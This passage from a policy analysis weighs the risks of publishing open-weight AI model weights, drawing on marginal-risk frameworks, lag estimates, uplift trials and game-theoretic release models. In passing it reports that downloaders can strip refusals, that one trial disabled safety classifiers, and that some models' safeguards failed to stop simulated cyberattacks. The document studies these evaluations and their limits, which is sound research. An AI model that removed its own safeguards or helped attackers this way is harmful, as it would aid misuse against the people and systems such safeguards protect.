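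Average patch times can mislead because they fall if AI models find thousands of minor flaws that are easy to fix, even if dangerous flaws take as long to fix as before. A validated patch also protects nobody until people install it. It would be better to track serious flaws separately and record when, say, 90 per cent of affected systems had the fix.

Another possible criterion is how often independent teams can replicate safety results. Replication is hard when the developer of a closed model changes or withdraws the version used in the original study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open-weight models where possible, and reviewers to reject papers that don't adequately justify relying on closed ones.

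Publishing weights makes replication cheaper, so replications could become more common without any new safety discovery. Researchers may also choose small models and easy experiments. A failed replication can be as valuable as a successful one if it stops developers from relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

The lag between a capability and its safeguard comes closest to the exposure in the example, but somebody has to decide when each has arrived. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* would count as a safeguard if the standard were withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but not if the standard included an attacker who also supplies documents.

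The average lag can also look too short because it includes only capabilities that already have a safeguard. Suppose two safeguards arrived 6 and 10 months after the capabilities they address, while a third capability has gone 30 months without one. The two completed cases average 8 months, but all three already average more than 15, and that figure is still rising. A regulator should therefore publish the unfinished cases along with the average.

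## Expected harm, substitutes and irreversible release

Even without safeguards, a dangerous capability harms people only if somebody misuses it. Published weights can make misuse easier, but how much easier depends on what attackers could do without them. A regulator also has to consider how soon somebody else would publish an equivalent model, and whether to decide now or wait for better evidence.

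### Marginal risk

The first section defined marginal risk as the harm that a release adds to what people could do anyway. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
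5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right, but they didn't show that open-weight models had made misuse worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular victims, and many of these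 models could run on a phone.

A large marginal risk doesn't guarantee that restricting new releases will help. Image models already in circulation are good enough for abusers, so Kapoor and colleagues favour acting against models adapted for abuse and against the distribution of abusive images.

The conclusion about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Those assumptions look weaker after the 2026 tests described below, so a regulator would have to repeat the analysis for each new generation of models.

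The harm added by publication also depends on the baseline. Suppose criminals cause $100 million of harm a year with existing tools. If a developer sold only hosted access to its new model, some criminals would get past the safeguards, and the total would rise to $130 million. If it published the weights, the total would be $150 million. Publication therefore adds $50 million compared with not releasing the model, but $20 million compared with hosted access. If the restriction would leave the hosted service running, the relevant figure is $20 million.

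Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known threats and doesn't weigh the added risk against the added benefits. The framework therefore provides one input to the welfare test.

### Small increments that add up

People who worry about safety often reply that each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increments can add up, as the first section noted about DeepSeek's policy. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises yearly harm by no more than 10 per cent over what existing models allow. If harm starts at $100 million a year and ten releases each add the full 10 per cent the rule permits, it reaches about $259 million.

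A regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed date and allow a total increase of, say, 50 per cent. The fifth release would then break the limit. But this method can lead to bad decisions about individual models. If five foreign developers have already published equivalents, refusing a sixth model prevents almost no harm, yet under the fixed baseline all the harm since the starting date still counts against it.

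A single release should be judged by the harm it adds today, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, but a general rule should be judged by the harm from all the releases it would permit. If other developers follow a rule that compares each new model with those already published, the harm a single release adds today omits part of its effect, because publishing that model makes later, stronger ones permissible.

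Simultaneous releases cause a similar problem. Suppose two developers are about to publish equally capable models, and the total harm would be $40 million whether one or both were published. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds no harm if the other goes ahead. Only a rule or an agreement that covers both developers can prevent the $40 million of harm.

However, the increases in harm from successive releases don't always accumulate. If defenders cut yearly harm by 10 per cent between one release and the next, yearly harm after the ten releases is slightly lower than it was before the first. A regulator should therefore track total yearly harm as well as the increase from each release.

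### How soon a substitute appears

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 its estimate was around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

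General capability can be a poor guide to a particular danger. For cyber abilities, the previous section gave a lag of four to seven months, from July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two ends of this range come from different tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.
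- In simulated attacks on a corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so they probably look slightly worse than they are. AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

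Other estimates are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matched the model's cyber abilities to those of a closed model from February, four months earlier, and its general abilities to those of one from December, six months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a cyber lag of about 5.7 months, from a study by Lyptus Research. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. These studies used different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

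All these figures depend on the choice of benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but lower than both on a test of building attacks from them. It therefore lagged only on the second test.

Developers can also tune models, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. The analysis also notes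 that some private tests run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose poorer service may exaggerate the gap.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters when a regulator is deciding whether a leading closed developer may publish its best model. If the developer already leads the open-weight field, the date of the next open-weight release matters more. In 2026, GLM-5.2 appeared in June, the weights of Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Stopping one of their developers from publishing might have delayed access to comparable weights by only weeks, but restricting all of them could have had a much larger effect.

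Some people cannot use a substitute on the day it appears. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match frontier models. The formal comparison in the next section therefore allows for different groups obtaining substitutes at different times.

### Evidence on harm

Expected harm from one kind of misuse is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage each success causes. Publishing weights could raise all three. Most studies measure something related to the chance of success, but their methods differ widely.

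*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial that tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

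Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

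Too few people succeeded for the main comparison to be very informative. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in a further analysis that they hadn't planned. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, though a small disadvantage is possible. A tenfold increase looks very unlikely for these models and users.

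The trial used closed models with their classifiers off, which makes them similar to what a downloader can get by removing an open-weight model's safeguards. Its comparison with ordinary internet use also fits one of Kapoor and colleagues' baselines. The main difficulty is that the models tested are now dated. The strongest one available to participants, by Epoch AI's index, was GPT-5, which was added partway through the trial. By April 2026 Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored about the same on that index, and stronger open-weight models have followed.

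There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Written tests would suggest a much larger effect, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The trial gives reason not to treat such scores as a measure of what beginners can do in a laboratory. But it didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it didn't include experts, who might be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues say it may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

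In 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful uses, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This design suits published weights because a skilled attacker can do the same after a release. But it tests the model's capabilities without measuring how much a person could achieve with its help. OpenAI also judged its own model against its own threshold, and gpt-oss is far weaker than the open-weight models of 2026.

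CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the result is some evidence about the model's safeguards but little evidence of how much the model would help an attacker. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals in any case.

**Simulated attacks.** An attack on the simulated network that AISI used to test GLM-5.2 has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

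One success in ten is not very reassuring if an attacker can easily try again. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance, would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders, and the attacker starts with access to it. In a real company, the first failed attempt might raise an alarm. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

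In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received the updates. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because Firefox is widely used. It doesn't show how many criminals would pay the $1,000, or how much more they could do with published weights than with a closed model.

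Reports of actual attacks have the same gap. Axios mentions that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but the attackers might have managed without them. For both biology and cyberattacks, then, the evidence supports some added harm from AI but doesn't yet show how much of it comes from publishing weights.

### The value of waiting

The first section introduced option value, the gain from keeping a decision open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it matters more for irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. If the owner preserves it this year, they can still develop it next year, but they can't undo development. An analysis that compares only the average costs and benefits of developing now will therefore make development look too attractive, even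 to someone who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights now yields a benefit of $10 billion this year and $90 billion in later years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication also causes a loss of $600 billion. All amounts are in present values, and the numbers are invented.

| Decision | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
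|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait a year, publish only if safe | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish | 90 | −510 | 30 |

Waiting is worth 81, compared with 40 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. Compared with publishing now, waiting loses 10 in benefits this year and another 9 on average because a dangerous model's later benefits are lost, but it avoids an expected loss of 60. A regulator who can only choose between publishing now and never publishing should allow publication.

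The option of waiting makes the regulator much less tolerant of danger. If the only alternative is never to publish, publication is worthwhile when the chance of danger is below about 17 per cent. If the regulator can wait a year and learn whether the model is dangerous, publishing at once is better only when that chance is below about 2 per cent.

#### When somebody else publishes

The example assumes that nobody else publishes an equivalent model. Let s be the probability that, in the dangerous case, others do so after the year of waiting, bringing the same loss of 600 and the same later benefits of 90. The value of waiting becomes

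81 + 0.1 × s × (90 − 600) = 81 − 51s

Waiting is then no longer worthwhile when s is above about 0.80. At s = 1, waiting yields 30, the same as if the regulator learned nothing, because it can no longer act on what it learns.

Here s is the chance that somebody publishes a model after a year that has revealed the danger. The lag estimates indicate that open-weight developers usually catch up within a year, so s could be close to 1. It could be lower if some developers hold back once the danger is known, as DeepSeek's policy and Alibaba's closed flagship suggest they might. But a single developer that doesn't believe the evidence would be enough to raise s, so the regulator has to consider the least cautious capable developer.

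Waiting can also be the better choice when a substitute is certain to appear, if defenders use the year to prepare. With s = 1 and a reduced loss L, waiting yields 90 − 0.1L, which is more than 40 whenever L is below 500. In this example, a reduction of just over a sixth is therefore enough to make waiting better.

#### What a year can reveal

The figure of 81 also rests on the strong assumption that a year of waiting reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. If tests catch only a fraction d of dangerous models, and never flag a safe one by mistake, the value of waiting is

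30 + 51 × d × (1 − s)

For waiting to be better than immediate publication, the tests must catch about 20 per cent of dangerous models if there are no substitutes, and about 39 per cent if s is 0.5. If the tests caught every dangerous model but also blocked half of the safe ones, waiting would have almost no advantage, even without substitutes.

Whether real tests are good enough depends on the danger. A year is long enough to test a model's ability to attack software, and developers can learn more by letting selected people use the model first. Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios. But some dangers may appear only after thousands of people have modified the weights and combined the model with other tools, so waiting longer to release the weights would not reveal them.

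A hosted service also reduces the benefit lost by waiting. If it provides 7 of this year's 10 units of benefit without the risk of the large loss, waiting is worth 88 instead of 81. The case for delay is therefore stronger when people can already use the model in another form.

Option value is a reason to wait only while useful information is still expected. A regulator that postpones a decision should say in advance what it expects to learn and by when, because otherwise the delay can become a ban that nobody has justified.

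### Catastrophic tails

In the example, a 10 per cent chance of danger reduced the value of immediate publication from 100 to 40. Much smaller probabilities can matter just as much if the possible loss is large enough. Here is another invented case:

| Result of publication | Probability | Harm ($ billion) | Share of expected harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse | 98.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
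| Major incident | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Expected harm is $1.2 billion, and the catastrophe accounts for more than four fifths of it. Expected harm would fall to about $0.3 billion if the catastrophe's probability were 0.01 per cent, and rise to about $10 billion if it were 1 per cent. Two analysts who agree entirely about ordinary misuse and major incidents could therefore still disagree about the total by a factor of more than thirty.

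Past releases can't settle a disagreement about a small probability of catastrophe. If 300 releases have caused no catastrophe, then by the statistical rule of three we can be 95 per cent confident that the probability per release is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that future releases resemble past ones, but new models are more capable.

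The size of the loss is almost as hard to estimate. An analyst has to decide how far an engineered epidemic would spread, how to value the deaths, and whether to count people who would otherwise have been born later. Commey treats the value of a catastrophe as an input that the user supplies. Economists' models of growth and risk, which a later section discusses, show how much depends on that choice.

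#### Fat tails

A table with three rows also hides a difficulty, because losses can be of any size. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as that of people's heights, extreme values become rare so quickly that they hardly affect the average. In a fat-tailed one, they become rare slowly. A common fat-tailed form is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α, for x above m

where m is the smallest loss and α (alpha) expresses how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as unlikely to be exceeded. The average loss is αm / (α − 1) when α is above 1. With m at $10 million, that gives $20 million if α is 2 and $110 million if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

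In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that not knowing how widely losses vary can be enough to produce a fat tail, even if the losses themselves are thin-tailed. An analyst who has seen only a few cases must allow for the possibility that losses vary far more than those cases suggest, and averaging over the possibilities gives a fat-tailed distribution. Weitzman also assumed that each further dollar of loss hurts more as people get poorer. In his model of climate change, the fat tail and this assumption together mean that the amount society should pay to avoid the risk has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one.

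Weitzman's argument seems to apply to powerful AI models, for which there are few relevant observations. But losses have a limit, since a catastrophe can't destroy more than everything people value, and the result may depend heavily on where an analyst sets that limit. William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's conclusion holds only under special conditions, including strong assumptions about how people value extreme losses.

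Another problem with the fat-tail argument for restriction is that restriction may also have a catastrophic tail, through irreversible losses such as the political capture mentioned in the first section. If both choices had infinite expected losses, comparing those losses would give no answer. An analyst who includes the worst case from publication should therefore also include the worst case from restriction.

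A regulator can avoid choosing a single probability of catastrophe by calculating the probability at which its decision would change. If publication in the table's example brought $5 billion of benefits, it would pass the test as long as the chance of a catastrophe was below about 0.5 per cent. Experts whose estimates are all far below that figure can agree to publish even if their estimates differ. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the decision depends on a probability nobody can measure, and the regulator should say so when announcing it.

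## A formal comparison of four release policies

Withholding a model can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to hinder, as discussed in the first section. Commey's preprint analyses this possibility mathematically. It assumes a laboratory has finished training a model useful for both attack and defence, and compares four policies to find which would be best for society.

### Policies and actors

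- **Controlled access:** the weights stay private, and users reach the model through a hosted service.
- **Early access for defenders:** selected security teams get the model first, and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, on a date it has fixed in advance.
- **Safeguarded release:** the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with protections such as trained refusals.
- **Minimally restricted release:** the laboratory publishes the weights at once with few protections.

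Three groups matter for the comparison. Sophisticated adversaries can look for another way to get the same capability if the laboratory withholds its model. Opportunistic misusers mostly can't, and their number grows as access gets easier. Dispersed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and hospitals that protect their own systems or other people's software.

In Commey's model, harm comes from two sources. One is the gap between what sophisticated adversaries can do and what defenders can do. A large gap causes disproportionately more harm than a small one, and the gap narrows as more defenders take part, because they look after different software in different places. The other is opportunistic misuse, which Commey counts separately as a yearly amount of harm.

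Sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards. Under the preprint's baseline values, safeguards still deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, but they also make defenders 13 per cent less effective.

### How long each group waits

Under controlled access, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a random time. This happens at a constant rate of λS per year for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

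Each rate combines several routes, such as theft, purchase through intermediaries and a rival's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Whether a model is adequate depends on the task. A model that finds software flaws as well as the withheld model does may still be much worse at carrying out a whole attack.

To compare the groups, Commey calculates how much access each one has under restriction, giving later years less weight. Somebody who obtains a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, so their discounted access is

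∫ e^(−ρt) dt from T to infinity = e^(−ρT) / ρ

T is random, so the next step is to average e^(−ρT) over all possible waits. With a constant rate λ, the average is λ/(λ + ρ), which gives

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

The preprint sets the discount rate ρ at 0.35. Adversaries then have 2.088 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.905. Restriction therefore gives adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years. The advantage is positive whenever λS is greater than λD.

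### Why the advantage doesn't settle the question

With immediate release, both groups would have 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of access. Restriction thus takes 0.77 discounted years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. Although defenders lose more access, restriction still reduces harm from this source if harm is proportional to access and a year of adversary access does more than about 1.24 times the harm that a year of defender access prevents.

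The comparison also leaves out opportunistic misusers. Commey includes them by calculating how much capability immediate release would add for each group by a given date. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, release adds q·e^(−λt) by time t, because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. After one year, with q at 1 for every group, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders and almost 1 for opportunistic misusers, who would otherwise have had almost none of this capability.

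Release can also add more for adversaries than for defenders. If defenders are faster, with λD at 1.5 and λS at 0.2, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. If adversaries are faster, with λS at 2 and λD at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders, release adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

### The release threshold

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less a restriction achieves. For a simplified version in which harm is proportional to capability, Commey derives the rate λS* above which publication is better than controlled access:

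λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is a ratio. Its numerator is how much worse publication would be than control if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. Its denominator is the total discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the first day.

The formula works because λS/(λS + ρ) is the share of adversaries' access that a restriction fails to prevent. At the baseline rates it is 73 per cent. Publication is the better policy when this share exceeds θ.

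Suppose adversaries who had the model from the first day would cause $10 billion of harm. This figure and the others below are invented, except for ρ, which is 0.35 as before.

| Publication's disadvantage if adversaries never find a substitute | θ | Threshold λS* | Average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 0.3 | 0.15 | 6.7 years |
| $6 billion | 0.6 | 0.53 | 1.9 years |
| $9 billion | 0.9 | 3.15 | 4 months |
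| $12 billion | 1.2 | None | Control is always better |
| None (a $1 billion advantage) | −0.1 | None | Publication is always better |

With a disadvantage of $12 billion, control remains better by $2 billion even if adversaries find a substitute immediately, because it still prevents opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses. In the last row, publication benefits other people so much that it would be worthwhile even if control kept the model from adversaries permanently.

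### Early access for defenders

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they have working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the period of early access lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

If defenders need an average of two years (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λS = 4), one year of early access succeeds with probability 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11 per cent. Extending it indefinitely would barely help, because the probability can't exceed one in nine. With the baseline rates, μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95, one year succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. A regulator should therefore estimate how fast defenders can work before setting the length of early access.

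Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 50 selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, offers some idea of μ. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, but said that people's capacity to check reports and write fixes had become the bottleneck, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

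Half a year later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a count by a security company, found that only 217 of the 37,966 flaws Anthropic had publicly listed were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

An average of two weeks per patch would make μ about 26 a year, while 217 fixes in seven months would make it about 0.01. Neither is a good estimate. The two-week figure leaves out the time users take to install the patch. VulnCheck's total includes duplicates and findings that Anthropic later withdrew, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The choice still matters, because if adversaries need a year on average, one year of early access succeeds 96 per cent of the time with the first value and less than 1 per cent of the time with the second.

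Organisations that fix their own code seem to be faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, though this figure covers discoveries, not repairs.

The number of defenders with access matters as well as their speed. In the baseline, selected defenders provide 48 per cent of the defensive reach that publication would. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, but said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Counting the partners understates how much they can protect, since Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could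 affect more than 100 million people.

Publishing the weights wouldn't necessarily speed up patching. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. A team in that position needs more people to check and fix flaws, and another source of AI-generated reports could slow it down.

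### The baseline result

For the full comparison, Commey drops the assumption that harm is proportional to capability and searches for the best length of early access, up to two years. The best length at the baseline is 1.72 years, but Commey warns in the preprint against treating this as a recommendation because it is so close to the limit.

The table divides each policy's welfare into parts, using the preprint's equations and baseline values. The units are arbitrary.

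| | Controlled access | Early access | Safeguarded release | Minimally restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from the capability gap | −1.62 | −1.04 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
| Irreversible loss | 0 | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−1.46** | **−1.07** | **−1.11** | **−1.96** |

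All four totals are negative because they include harm that would occur under any policy, so only the differences between them matter. Early access scores slightly higher than safeguarded release. Controlled access nearly eliminates opportunistic misuse, but it leaves defenders poorly equipped against adversaries who find substitutes, and it gives up most of the benefits. Minimally restricted release equips defenders best but has the lowest total because of opportunistic misuse.

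### The simulation

Because the baseline values are invented, Commey repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded release is best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, early access in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent.

A 43.6 per cent share means that safeguarded release wins in that fraction of the combinations. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody has shown that the real world is equally likely to resemble each combination. They also change with the ranges Commey chooses, without any new evidence about AI. The share for controlled access rises to 32.3 per cent when Commey widens the ranges, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4 per cent, and falls to 7.7 per cent when Commey narrows them.

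The shares also don't measure how much a policy wins by. Early access wins 642 combinations, but in 118 of these its lead is less than 0.01 units, which is practically a tie.

The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs change the result. For each input, the next table gives the share of combinations in which controlled access is best when that input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

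| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Irreversible loss under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Extra benefits from wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

Opportunistic misuse has the largest effect, followed by the benefits of access. The relative speed of adversaries, the preprint's central idea, matters only about as much as the losses that controlled access might cause. The share for safeguarded release rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent as dispersed defenders become more productive.

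A separate test accounts for the time people need to start using published weights, for example because they lack hardware. With the other inputs at their baseline values, immediate safeguarded release then beats early access only if defenders can start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

### Assumptions that could change the ranking

The preprint has a single author, who acknowledges using AI tools to develop the text and code. The code is public, so others can check the calculations, but nobody has collected the data needed to check the inputs.

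Commey keeps the discount rate ρ at 0.35 throughout, so a benefit ten years away counts for 3 per cent of one today. This helps early access in a questionable way, because postponing publication by 1.72 years reduces the present value of the irreversible loss from 0.38 to 0.21 even if defenders make no use of the time. That reduction is more than three times early access's lead over safeguarded release.

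At the 5 per cent rate used in the first section, with everything else unchanged, the preprint's formulas rank immediate safeguarded release above early access of any length up to two years. The damage from an engineered epidemic would outlast the models, which weakens the argument that a high rate is justified because models soon become obsolete.

The model assumes a constant rate of acquisition, so an adversary who has searched for two years is no more likely to succeed in the next month than one who has just started. It also assumes that the two groups' waiting times are independent, but when a rival publishes its weights, both groups can get them on the same day.

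If such releases add 2 a year to both baseline rates, so that one would arrive after six months on average, the adversaries' advantage falls from 0.18 to about 0.02 discounted years. The advantage would be larger if many defenders lacked the hardware, or if a ban on foreign models stopped law-abiding defenders from using the weights while criminals ignored it.

The assumed yearly benefits are 0.08 for controlled access, 0.17 during early access, 0.34 for safeguarded release and 0.40 for minimally restricted release. The simulation varies the size of these differences but never the order, which Commey calls the most consequential structural assumption. If the benefit advantage of safeguarded release over controlled access were half its baseline size, controlled access would be the better of the two.

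The ordering could be wrong. The model has no prices, competing developers or research budgets, so the benefit figures must include all the effects of market competition. If a restriction funded enough innovation to outweigh its static losses, controlled access might have the highest benefits in the long run.

The baseline value for the irreversible loss from safeguarded release is 0.38. Controlled access would rank above safeguarded release if this loss were greater than about 0.73, but the main simulation only includes values up to 0.65. A regulator who thinks a catastrophe is reasonably likely could choose a much larger value and would then prefer controlled access almost regardless of the other inputs. A regulator who fears political capture could instead raise the loss from control to favor safeguarded release, and the simulation can't be used to determine which regulator is right.

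### Two other game models

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines early access more closely. In its model, a laboratory first chooses how long defenders have sole access to a new AI model. A defender and an attacker then race in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or derive one from the published patch, a route that Commey leaves out.

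Giving both sides the same model hardly helps the defender in this race, because it also helps the attacker finish a shorter task sooner. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues find that 24 weeks of early access is best and reduces attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release. Across four such steps, early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of their random draws.

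Like Commey's shares, those percentages are not probabilities of being right. The draws vary only the models' abilities, which Landolt and colleagues estimated by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts. They also chose the penalty for delay from a range in which a limited period of early access comes out best. Their attacker can't obtain a substitute before the 24 weeks end, although open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months. Commey allows for an earlier substitute and for the contribution of many dispersed defenders, so the two models can disagree about immediate release without either containing a mistake.

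Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask instead why developers who are racing each other would publish at all. In their model, publishing brings a developer outside help but also helps its rivals, and each developer cares about its position relative to its best rival.

Suppose three developers have 100, 90 and 60 points of progress, and publishing adds 5 points to a developer's own total. If the weakest developer's model adds 2 points to the leader's total, publishing it narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 37. If the leader's model adds 8 points to the second developer's total, publishing it cuts the leader's advantage from 10 points to 7. The weakest developer therefore publishes and the leader doesn't, which fits Habibi's finding that developers with a large lead publish less often.

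Mladenovic and colleagues define social welfare as total scientific progress, with no deduction for misuse. Their model can help predict who will publish, and so how soon substitutes will appear, but it can't show whether publication is good.

### What somebody would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that a regulator would need and that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route.
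2. How long different kinds of defenders take to obtain one they may legally use, and at what cost.
3. How long it takes to get from access to tested, working protection.
4. How many attackers only easy public access would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra protection comes from wider participation, and how the cost of turning capability into attacks compares with that of turning it into protection.
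6. How often hosted services block legitimate security work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive records can stay inside the defender's organisation.

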